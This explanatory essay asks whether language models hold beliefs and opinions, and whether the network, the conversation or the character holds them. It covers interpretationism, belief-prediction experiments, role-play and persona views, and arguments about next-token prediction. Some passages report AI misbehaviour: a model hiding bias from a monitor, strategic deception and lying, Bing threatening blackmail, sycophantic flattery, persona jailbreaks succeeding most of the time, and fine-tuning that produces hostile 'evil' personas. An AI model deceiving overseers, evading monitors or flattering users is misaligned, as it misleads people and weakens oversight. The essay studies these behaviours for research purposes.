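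Representationalists disagree, because they think a belief is an internal state that represents something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence of representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers change so much from prompt to prompt.

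The definition includes the word "rational" because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, we can explain any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. A man who walks into a lamp post may have thought it was made of rubber, or may have wanted a bruise. Unless we assume that he mostly believes and does what is sensible in his circumstances, every such explanation fits, so none helps us predict what he will do. People don't fully meet this standard either, so "sufficiently well" has to leave room for mistakes, and the definition doesn't specify how much.

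### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a stronger conclusion by a shorter route. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France and answered it. They then add principles that connect one mental feature with another:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
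- Anything that can be relied on for correct answers across a topic has knowledge of it, and therefore beliefs about it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and therefore has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with knowledge, desires and plans. They set aside consciousness and do not claim that belief consists in any particular causal role or pattern of behaviour. The principles in their argument only have to be reasonable inferences, such as concluding from someone's action that she had an intention. We do this with people all the time without looking at their neurons, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to be stricter with ChatGPT.

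They also don't accept a model's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that children have minds. This is a good reply to someone who infers from an error that a model has no beliefs at all. But it doesn't show that a model understands a concept it fails to apply, since a child who can't find a rhyme has a mind but may still not understand rhyme schemes.

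The weakness of the argument is its starting observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator responds correctly to many different arithmetic questions. If that counts as answering them, the same principles imply that the calculator has knowledge, intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever could reply that nobody naturally describes a calculator as understanding a question, whereas ChatGPT also makes suggestions, tells jokes and withdraws a mistake when a user corrects it. But then the observation depends on a judgement about which behaviour is rich enough to count as understanding, and skeptics dispute that judgement. Someone who is surer that ChatGPT has no goals than that it literally answers questions can also use the same principles to conclude that it doesn't answer them.

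The uncertainty also compounds. If each inference from answering to acting, from acting to intending and from intending to having goals were 90% reliable, a model that definitely answers would be only 73% likely to have goals. Cappelen and Dever think the parts support each other, so evidence of goals would also strengthen the case for actions. This is reasonable if some of that evidence doesn't depend on the initial observation that the model answers.

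### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists need evidence about how well beliefs predict what models do. Smolin and Wilder, an economist and a machine learning researcher, published a direct test in September 2026. They chose three subjects in which a model has to answer a yes-or-no question under uncertainty. In the first, the model judged whether a patient from an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, given what one of the other players could see. In the third, it judged which of two versions of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

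Each subject had 500 cases. The researchers put 16 prompts about every case to nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One prompt asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. The second offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. The third described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who only cares about the average result should say yes to all three when the probability p is above 1/3, because 2p is then greater than 1 − p.

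Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model's 16 answers about a case depend on a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief that the answer to the question is yes. They required that the 16 answers be independent of each other given z, and that a higher z always make the model more likely to act. Without such restrictions, the assumption would fit any behaviour, since one number with enough decimal places can encode all the answers.

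The researchers fitted the connection between z and each type of answer on one group of cases, then tested it on new cases. They estimated z from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three subjects and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference.

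For one real patient described to a model, z might be 0.6. To predict what the model does with an instruction to act above a threshold τ, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A z of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 and a logit of 0.405. A threshold of 1/3 has odds of 0.5 and a logit of −0.693. The difference is 1.099. If α is 0 and β is 1, the logit of acting is also 1.099, which corresponds to odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75. If β is 4, the odds are 3⁴, or 81, and the probability is about 0.99. With the same threshold and α still at 0, other values of z give the following:

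| Degree of belief z | Chance of acting, β = 1 | Chance of acting, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 99% |

When β is 4, the curve is steep, and the model nearly always acts if z is well above the threshold and rarely acts if it is well below. The belief and the instruction are then almost enough to predict the decision, as one would expect of a rational agent. When β is 1, much of what the model does depends on something else, or on chance. The curves got steeper from weaker to stronger models. But a steep curve doesn't show that the belief is correct, because a model could be consistently wrong about kidneys.

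The number α measures a general readiness to act. If β is 1 and α is −1, the model is as likely to act as not when z is 0.58, although its instructions put the threshold at 1/3. Smolin and Wilder found such shifts in weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent instruction. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still turn down a bet at 2 to 1. If its bias against betting is consistent, z still predicts its choices, even though the model looks incoherent. The shifts had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

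A belief ought to help an observer predict kinds of behaviour they have not yet seen. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula on two of the three ways of posing a decision and predicted the third, then did the same with the three subjects, and finally predicted decisions where both the subject and the way of posing them were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained around 60% to 80% of the variation, but they were much less accurate for the weaker ones. With the best models, one plain request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success above chance, so an observer could skip most of the prompts.

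### Branching from the same case

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same description of him, so z might only summarise that description, and the answers might agree because any sensible reading of it points the same way. Smolin and Wilder's last experiment helps address this possibility, although they designed it to test whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one run of it.

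The researchers tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each subject. For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without having to settle on a number. The researchers then started five new runs from each piece and asked every run for a probability. Runs from the same piece tended to agree, but different pieces could lead to quite different probabilities. These differences between pieces accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a single case.

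In a longer version, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all 16 prompts after each. The decisions a model made after one piece of reasoning generally matched the probabilities it gave after that same piece better than those it gave after another, sometimes by a wide margin. The patient's description cannot explain this, because it stayed the same within each case. The reasoning changed the model's estimate, which affected both the probabilities it reported and the decisions it made. A skeptic may say that the reasoning is just more text in the input. An interpretationist will not see this as a problem, because people's beliefs also depend on what they have just been thinking.

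### Thermostats and tables

We can predict a thermostat's behaviour very well by saying that it turns the heating on when it "believes" the room is below 20 degrees, because it "wants" the room to be warmer. This seems to be a problem for interpretationism. Some interpretationists accept that a thermostat has one or two very minimal beliefs. Others can say that we should attribute beliefs only when doing so predicts more than a simpler description would. "It switches on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much, so attributing a belief adds nothing. Wilder similarly insists that being predictable is not enough for having beliefs.

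A slightly cleverer device is harder to dismiss. A programmer could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age, weight and medical history, compares it with the threshold in the question, and answers all 16 prompts. The calculated risk would predict the program's decisions perfectly, so the program would do better than the language models did on the medical part of Smolin and Wilder's test. High concordance therefore can't be enough for belief in any rich sense. But the same language model handles patients, werewolves and experiments from ordinary written descriptions, and nobody gave it a formula for any of them. An interpretationist can conclude that the program has one thin belief per patient and the models have many richer ones. Someone who thinks the program has no beliefs will ask why doing the same thing on more subjects would create any.

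Ned Block's lookup-table machine, "Blockhead", is the hardest case for interpretationism. Block proposed it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Blockhead's builders list every possible conversation up to some length and store a sensible reply at each point. The machine's replies would be as easy to predict from beliefs and desires as a person's, so it has beliefs and desires on Goldstein and Lederman's definition. Most people find this hard to accept of a machine that only looks up its replies.

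Dennett's idea of a real pattern does not rule out Blockhead having beliefs. The machine stores its conversations in full, but his definition applies to the conversations themselves, which contain the same patterns as ours. An interpretationist can accept that Blockhead has beliefs, or say that the beliefs really belong to the people who filled in the table. She can also require that a believer produce its behaviour in a suitable way, but then belief no longer depends only on prediction.

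Nobody could build Blockhead, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that language models have a limited capacity to memorise, so Blockhead gives no direct reason to deny that they have beliefs. But anyone who is sure that Blockhead has no beliefs thinks that inner workings matter, so behavioural experiments like Smolin and Wilder's will not be enough to convince them that language models have beliefs.

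### What the test leaves out

The experiments test a small part of what we normally expect of beliefs. Each question has two possible answers, and the model makes one decision at a time. Smolin and Wilder check whether 16 answers about Jamie the suspected werewolf fit together, but not whether they fit with the model's estimates for the other players. If a game has exactly two werewolves and two other players have already been identified as them, the estimate for Jamie should drop to zero. People's beliefs are connected, so a change in one affects others, and the study doesn't test for that.

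The study also tests beliefs more than desires. The thresholds, bets and penalties set the model's goals, so a good result shows that the model can act on someone else's goals, but not whether it has any of its own. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about stances. No later fact could confirm the opinion that most zoos should close, although that opinion may rest on predictions that facts could confirm, such as how many species zoos will save.

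Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Someone who thinks a belief needs consciousness, a body or a commitment to defend it can agree with every prediction and call z an estimate rather than a belief. Millière and Buckner describe a compromise by David Chalmers, who would look for "generalized propositional attitudes" that leave out the special features of human belief. Researchers could study these without settling whether models have beliefs in the skeptic's sense.

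### Did the model lie?

Safety researchers can't easily avoid the question, because they want to know when a model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Other researchers prefer to study lying, meaning stating what one believes to be false. Under either definition, researchers have to know what the model believes, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show deception or lying.

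Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compare the problem with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, is harder to classify, because it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is to watch what the dog does when its owner obviously doesn't believe it. If it goes on whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit.

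Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that had learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may just have learned to write unkindly about some people. The researchers recommend changing the situation in ways that should alter what the model believes, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. An interpretationist would use the same method, whether or not the researchers share that view of belief.

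Smolin and Wilder see their results as support for work such as MASK, a benchmark for lying that assumes models have beliefs one can elicit. Simply asking a capable model for a probability seems to be a good way to measure its belief. If the model's decisions in a game of Werewolf then imply that Jamie is 90% likely to be a werewolf, but it tells the other players she is probably innocent, there is a good case for calling that a lie.

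The comparison works only if the belief stays the same. A prompt that puts pressure on a model may also change what it believes, and Smith and colleagues give evidence that some prompts do. The model then contradicts its earlier answer but is honest both times. They also think it is unclear whether a model that deceives while playing a part in a fictional scenario is trying to mislead anyone. A model that lied consistently in everything it did would appear, on a purely behavioural test, to believe its lies. An interpretationist can answer that the model must be disposed to act on the truth in some situation, since otherwise nothing would make its statements lies. That may be philosophically right, but testers might never think of that situation, or might very much want to avoid it. This is a large part of why safety researchers also look for signs of belief in a model's internal activations.

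The same question applies to the assistant's reply to the zookeeper. The assistant may have revised its estimate of how much good zoos do, kept its estimate and flattered him, or never had a settled estimate. An interpretationist would test these hypotheses by continuing the conversation. They might ask whether the zookeeper's sister should leave her savings to an average zoo or to a wildlife reserve, and see which hypothesis best predicted the advice.

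## Who would hold the stance: the network, the conversation or the character

Suppose the user who asked about zoos tells a friend that "the model thinks most zoos should close". "The model" could refer to any of three things that might hold this opinion: the network, this one conversation, or the helpful assistant in whose voice the network is writing. The same network may be running thousands of other conversations at the same time, and in one of them it may be writing a speech in praise of zoos because someone asked for one in the voice of a zoo director. On the role-play view, only the assistant has the opinion, and only in the sense that a fictional character such as Hamlet has opinions.

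### A network that plays parts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins with one way to turn a base model into a chatbot. A program places a hidden text before the user's first message. This text introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers (for example, as a friendly and knowledgeable assistant), and gives some sample dialogue laid out like a play. The network then continues the text, as it would any other. The most plausible continuation is what someone who fits the description would reply, so the network in effect plays that person.

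The user's messages also become part of the script, and they can add to the original description or override it. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to some users in February 2023 and threatened others with blackmail. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and rogue computers, so a conversation that starts to resemble such a story can lead the network to produce that character's lines.

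On this view we can still use words like "believes" and "wants", as long as we apply them to the character. Suppose a network's weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the chatbot claims that France are the champions. The character is a well-informed person speaking from the standpoint of 2018, who would believe this. The network believes nothing, so it is neither honestly mistaken nor lying. Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a chatbot's behavior is "role-play all the way down", so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules) only brings out another character and doesn't reveal what the network really thinks.

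They concede that the distinction matters less once a chatbot can act. An email sent by a chatbot playing a vengeful character does the same damage whether or not anyone was really angry. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan expects that changes to the systems could gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to them more literally.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre, who settles the character while playing it, than an actor who has studied the part of Hamlet beforehand. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something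 that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

Suppose the object is metal, smaller than a shoe and found in kitchens, and the model now gives "spoon" a probability of 50%, "fork" 30% and "tin opener" 20%. Two regenerated replies will name different objects 62% of the time. An honest person who had thought of a spoon would name it every time.

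This is good evidence that the model had not committed to an object. Its internal state after reading a text depends only on the text and the weights, so each regenerated reply starts from practically the same state. If that state had already singled out the spoon, the model would almost always name the spoon. But naming the spoon every time would not show that the model had committed to it. At a temperature close to zero, the model would name the spoon every time because "spoon" is the most likely word, even if nothing had favoured spoons earlier in the game.

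One can test the opinion about zoos in the same way. If half of the regenerated replies say that most zoos should close and the other half defend them, the first reply did not report an opinion that was already there. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the model has a stable disposition to give it, as we would expect of either a stance or a stock phrase.

Stafford, in *"Yes, and" mode*, extends the point to everything about a chatbot, including its apparent personality and intentions, which he thinks "exist only in the performance". This goes too far, because in some tasks models do settle on something in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes research in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active inside the network before Claude wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".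 Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that a chatbot could write down its secret object in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models can do this if the harness keeps the reasoning in the input for later turns. So whether a model has committed to something beforehand has to be checked case by case.

### The weights, the machines and the conversation

If a model has beliefs or something like them, one still has to decide which of its outputs to attribute to the same believer. Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem and note that it arises even for someone who regards the beliefs as a useful fiction. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to draw the boundaries of an AI "self", including a whole lineage of models, and a model together with its tools and surroundings.

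The philosopher David Chalmers attributes the beliefs to the conversation. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. "Quasi" lets him discuss states that work like beliefs without deciding whether they are real beliefs. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that philosophers will eventually have to settle that question.

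Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons that Chalmers gave in 2025 for denying that a model's weights are what holds beliefs. The weights define an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. They do not change during a conversation. And they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits all of it. This third reason matters most for opinions. It is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's branching test, in which one network reached different probabilities for the same case after different reasoning. The third reason is weaker for plain facts. The network's output in nearly every conversation will fit the belief that Madrid lies south of Paris, so it does little harm to say that the network as a whole holds that belief.

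The hardware is an even worse candidate, because a company may process a user's first message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many users at once. Chalmers compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart to the customer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats the example.

Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a new quasi-agent begins, because the new model can't use the vectors that the old model stored for attention. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, for instance, it can use 64,000 stored signals from the first 100, each of 128 numbers. The new model has to process the transcript from the start and compute its own. If the switch came in the middle of the second line of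 the couplet, the plan to end on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end on "habit" instead.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. Ten replies may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript and the similarity of their weights. He calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored vectors provide a much richer connection than the transcript. But they also explain that companies usually don't send these vectors between servers. The new server recomputes them from the transcript, with almost identical results. The transcript and the weights therefore determine what the vectors contain, and Birch had already acknowledged both of those connections.

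A small experiment of theirs is a better answer to Birch. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had come to describe itself as conscious, and altered the stored vectors for the model's own earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one that it was a "language model". The result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it shows that the stored states affect what the model writes next.

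### Characters with and without a player

Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates, both based on personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as a character. On the "instance-persona" view, the believer is a stretch of one conversation in which the network keeps to one persona. On the "model-persona" view, the believer is whatever in the network produces that persona in every conversation where it appears.

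Three invented conversations show how the candidates differ. In the first, network M writes as the assistant throughout. In the second, M starts as the assistant and drifts into "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. In the third, the assistant persona stays the same, but the company replaces M with network N halfway through.

| Candidate | Believers | Who they are |
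|---|---|---|
| The weights | 2 | M and N |
| The conversation, whichever model runs it | 3 | One per conversation |
| One model's part of a conversation | 4 | One each in the first two conversations, two in the third |
| Instance-persona | 5 | The same four, with the second conversation divided between the assistant and Aura |
| Model-persona | 3 | M's assistant, M's Aura and N's assistant |

In an ordinary chat with one model and one persona, the conversation and the instance-persona coincide, so it doesn't matter which we credit with an opinion. Each persona view also has an awkward consequence. If Aura is a new believer, she starts with access to everything the assistant had already worked out. If M's assistant is a single believer, it may accept a claim in one conversation while rejecting it in another, with no memory connecting the two.

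Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also defend the character, but they locate it in the exchange between the user and the network. They rely on Dennett's test of efficient prediction. They compare the exchange to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Keeling and Street conclude that the game involves two minds, not four. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court, but one can predict everything the Queen does from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she makes a mistake and Callum interrupts the game to discuss the rules.

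They argue that the character in a chatbot conversation has no Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one conversation. Outside a dialogue, a post-trained network behaves much like a base model, and ascribing beliefs and desires to it does not help predict its behavior. That leaves the character as the one whose beliefs make the conversation predictable.

They also reject the idea that the user makes up the character. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If a second castaway joined him, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because nothing about the ball's behavior could show either of them to be wrong. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

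This argument works better for the default assistant than for the characters that users ask it to play. If a user tells the assistant to talk like a pirate and later asks about a drug overdose, the assistant will probably drop the accent, give medical advice and then offer to go back to the game. In this case, the assistant does correspond to Roberta. Keeling and Street accept that a thinly described character like "a pirate" may have no mind of its own.

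### Finding the assistant in the activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Five prompts and 240 questions per role gave 1,200 answers, and another language model judged which of them were in character. The researchers took the activations in a middle layer while the model wrote those answers, and averaged them into a vector for the role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

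axis = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

For example, if each vector had two numbers, subtracting a role average of (1, 2) from an assistant average of (4, 1) would give an axis of (3, −1). Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so its existence proves little. But Lu and colleagues also used the roles alone to find the direction along which they differed most. It ran from characters like the ghost and the bard to characters like the reviewer and the consultant, and it was very similar in all three models. The default assistant lay close to the consultant's end. In these models, characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

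The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting multiples of the axis as the models generated text. When told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it claimed that its name was C-17 and that it prayed to the god of the code. Llama was the most likely of the three to take on a new identity, and Gemma tended toward nonhuman ones.

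Steering toward the assistant had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to be someone who would help with a harmful request. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without the jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant made harmful answers significantly rarer. A milder method corrected the activations only when they fell below a typical level for the assistant. In Qwen and Llama, it removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

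The researchers computed the axis from post-trained models, but it also had an effect in base models. When they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B toward the assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. Post-training thus seems to build the assistant largely out of the kinds of helpful people that the network had already learned to imitate from its training text.

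Models also moved along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when discussing coding or writing, and drifted away from it when a user was in distress or wanted to discuss whether AI systems are conscious. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

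All three models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may keep to their character better. Finding a direction in the activations is also far from identifying a believer. *This Is So Claude!* makes this point about sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), arguing that researchers can turn a trait up or down without having found the boundaries of a mind.

### Is the assistant still a role?

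One objection to the role-play view is that it leaves the word "role" without a contrast. An actor who plays the Queen for an evening goes back to being herself afterwards, but a commercial chatbot writes as the assistant in almost every conversation and, on the role-play view, has no other self to return to. If the network has no opinion of its own about zoos, it makes little sense to dismiss the assistant's opinion as only part of an act. Shanahan and colleagues are less open to this objection than their successors, because they wrote mainly about base models, which have no default character.

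A defender of the role-play view can reply that something else can take the assistant's place, as the jailbreaks and the drifting conversations show. Beckmann and Butlin describe a more drastic case. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to express hostility to humans and recommend violence in answer to unrelated questions. The same training with secure code did not do this. In other studies, examples within a conversation were enough to bring out a similar "evil" persona, and the assistant was then hard to restore.

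This reply shows that the network and the assistant are different things, since one can continue without the other, but not that the assistant's opinions are a pretence. In 1848 an iron rod passed through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who had been responsible and who, by most accounts, became impulsive after the injury. People don't conclude from this change that he had only been pretending to be responsible before.

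The word "role" would be clearer if it were reserved for parts that the assistant plays while it remains in charge. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which the assistant played Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and still refused harmful requests. The refusals stopped when the researchers induced the character more deeply. Voldemort was a role only in the first case, because in the second he had replaced the assistant.

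Another study they cite, by Gilg and colleagues, found a direction in a model's activations that reflects how much the model favours a task. When the model wrote as the assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords). Under the evil persona, it was strong for phishing. The network apparently did not keep a single set of preferences across personas. This makes the character a better candidate than the weights for the holder of a stance, at least when the stance is a value judgment.

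The distinction could shrink. Developers such as Anthropic try to train each model to take on only one persona. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if this training fully succeeded, the model-persona view would amount to saying that the believer is the model. One could then find out what the model thinks about zoos by asking the assistant in many separate conversations, although it might still answer a zookeeper differently from everyone else.

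## What an account of the architecture does and does not settle

Many people see no need to ask who or what holds a language model's opinions, because the model only predicts the next token. As an argument about understanding, this runs:

1. Engineers train language models to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all that language models do.
3. Nothing that only predicts the next token can understand what a text is about.
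4. So language models do not understand what their texts are about.

Line 2 is plainly true if it means that the network outputs only probabilities for the next token, which Shanahan calls "an engineering fact". But that leaves open whether the network understands, just as a telegraph operator who sends only dots and dashes may or may not understand the telegrams. The argument needs line 2 to make the stronger claim that the network does nothing more interesting while computing its output.

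### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call the step from line 1 to line 2 the "redescription fallacy" and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, and it treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

A base model's probability for a token estimates how often such a text would continue with that token. After post-training on ratings and rewards, the probability also reflects which replies earned a reward, so it no longer forecasts any existing body of text. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare language models to Play-Doh, because developers went on to optimise the models for answering questions and giving advice. Play-Doh's makers first sold it as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children began to play with it, they added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by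 contrast, remains a water displacer in their view, although many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody redesigned it for that purpose.

This shows that "next-token predictor" no longer describes what an assistant is for. It shows less about what an assistant can do, because what something can do may differ from what it was designed to do. WD-40 lubricates a hinge whatever its makers intended, and a system designed to give advice may give bad advice.

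Confusing the training objective with the trained system is the more serious mistake, and it also affects arguments about base models. "Predict the next token" covers a wide variety of tasks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical critique of arguments against mental states in language models, gives the example of a text that reads "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word here is also a small exercise in logic. Training may fail to produce the ability to reason, but the objective doesn't rule it out. The objective also doesn't explain how models differ. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't account for why only one of them can explain how to whisk an egg.

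Line 3 needs its own support. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), which named the fallacy, points out that one could describe a piano as a collection of hammers striking strings and conclude that it can't produce harmony. That conclusion would follow only with evidence that no arrangement of hammers and strings can produce harmony. Searle, and Bender and Koller, offer reasons why a system of a certain kind could not understand, so their arguments don't commit this fallacy, though they may still fail.

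### When a simpler explanation wins

A more careful skeptic might say that next-token training makes understanding unnecessary as an explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions for such an argument. The simpler explanation must be incompatible with the one it is meant to replace, and it must be the better of the two.

Explanations at different levels are often compatible. Neural activity explains why someone reached for an umbrella, and so does her belief that it was raining. A skeptic who thinks matrix multiplication rules out beliefs has to explain why neural activity doesn't.

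One can also predict little about a model's behavior from next-token training alone. A model is predicting tokens both when it passes a false-belief test and when it fails a version in which the bag is transparent. Skeptics did expect such failures, but they based that expectation on the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, which a next-token predictor might or might not do. Research can usefully connect the training task to particular errors, but it has to examine those errors.

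The skeptic's argument succeeds in some cases. Training text is full of people describing their pains and joys, so we should expect a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that this explanation competes with the hypothesis that the model is conscious. The same reasoning applies to stances. People have written a great deal about zoos, so the sentence "I think most zoos should close" is weak evidence that the assistant holds that opinion.

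### The comparison with natural selection

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's label "Justaism" for dismissals of the form "it's just a next-token predictor". They reply that by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, and it produced animals that do mathematics and write novels, so a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

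Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases differ. Our ancestors lived in surroundings that were probably richer than a collection of web pages, and they competed for food and mates. These conditions may have favoured cognition in a way that predicting text does not. The text lacks pressures such as hunger and danger, which skeptics like Haugeland consider essential to understanding.

The mechanisms differ too. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the training of a single network as development, which is closer to one animal growing up than to evolution. On this account, selection happens among whole models, when companies copy and modify some and abandon others. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a closer parallel to evolution, in which a learner tries responses at random and repeats the successful ones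 more often, much as successful types spread in a population. But in pretraining, the training program calculates which way to shift each weight rather than trying responses at random.

Even with these differences, a simple objective does not imply a simple system. But the differences do limit what the comparison with natural selection can support. So does the fact that natural selection also produced moss, which has been under pressure to reproduce for hundreds of millions of years without coming to understand anything. The comparison therefore leaves open whether next-token training has produced a system more like humans or more like moss.

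### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels, and Keller and Eisenmann apply these levels to language models. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and the procedure it uses to solve it. The implementational level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure.

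The two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, address the same problem and could run on the same chip. They differ at the algorithmic level, where one consults a table and the other applies a formula. Many claims about language models fit into the same scheme:

| Claim | Level |
|---|---|
| "It predicts the next token" | Computational |
| "It reliably answers questions about physics" | Computational |
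| "It matches superficial patterns" | Algorithmic |
| "It has an internal model of how pressure works" | Algorithmic |
| "It is made of silicon and not living cells" | Implementational |

Engineers who equate understanding with ability need only the computational level, although they describe the problem much more richly than "predict the next token". Interpretationists also work at this level, since they ask what a system does and what it would be rational for it to do. Anyone who requires a particular inner structure makes a claim about the algorithmic level. Searle thinks no algorithm is enough and the causal powers of the material matter, so for him the implementational level is decisive.

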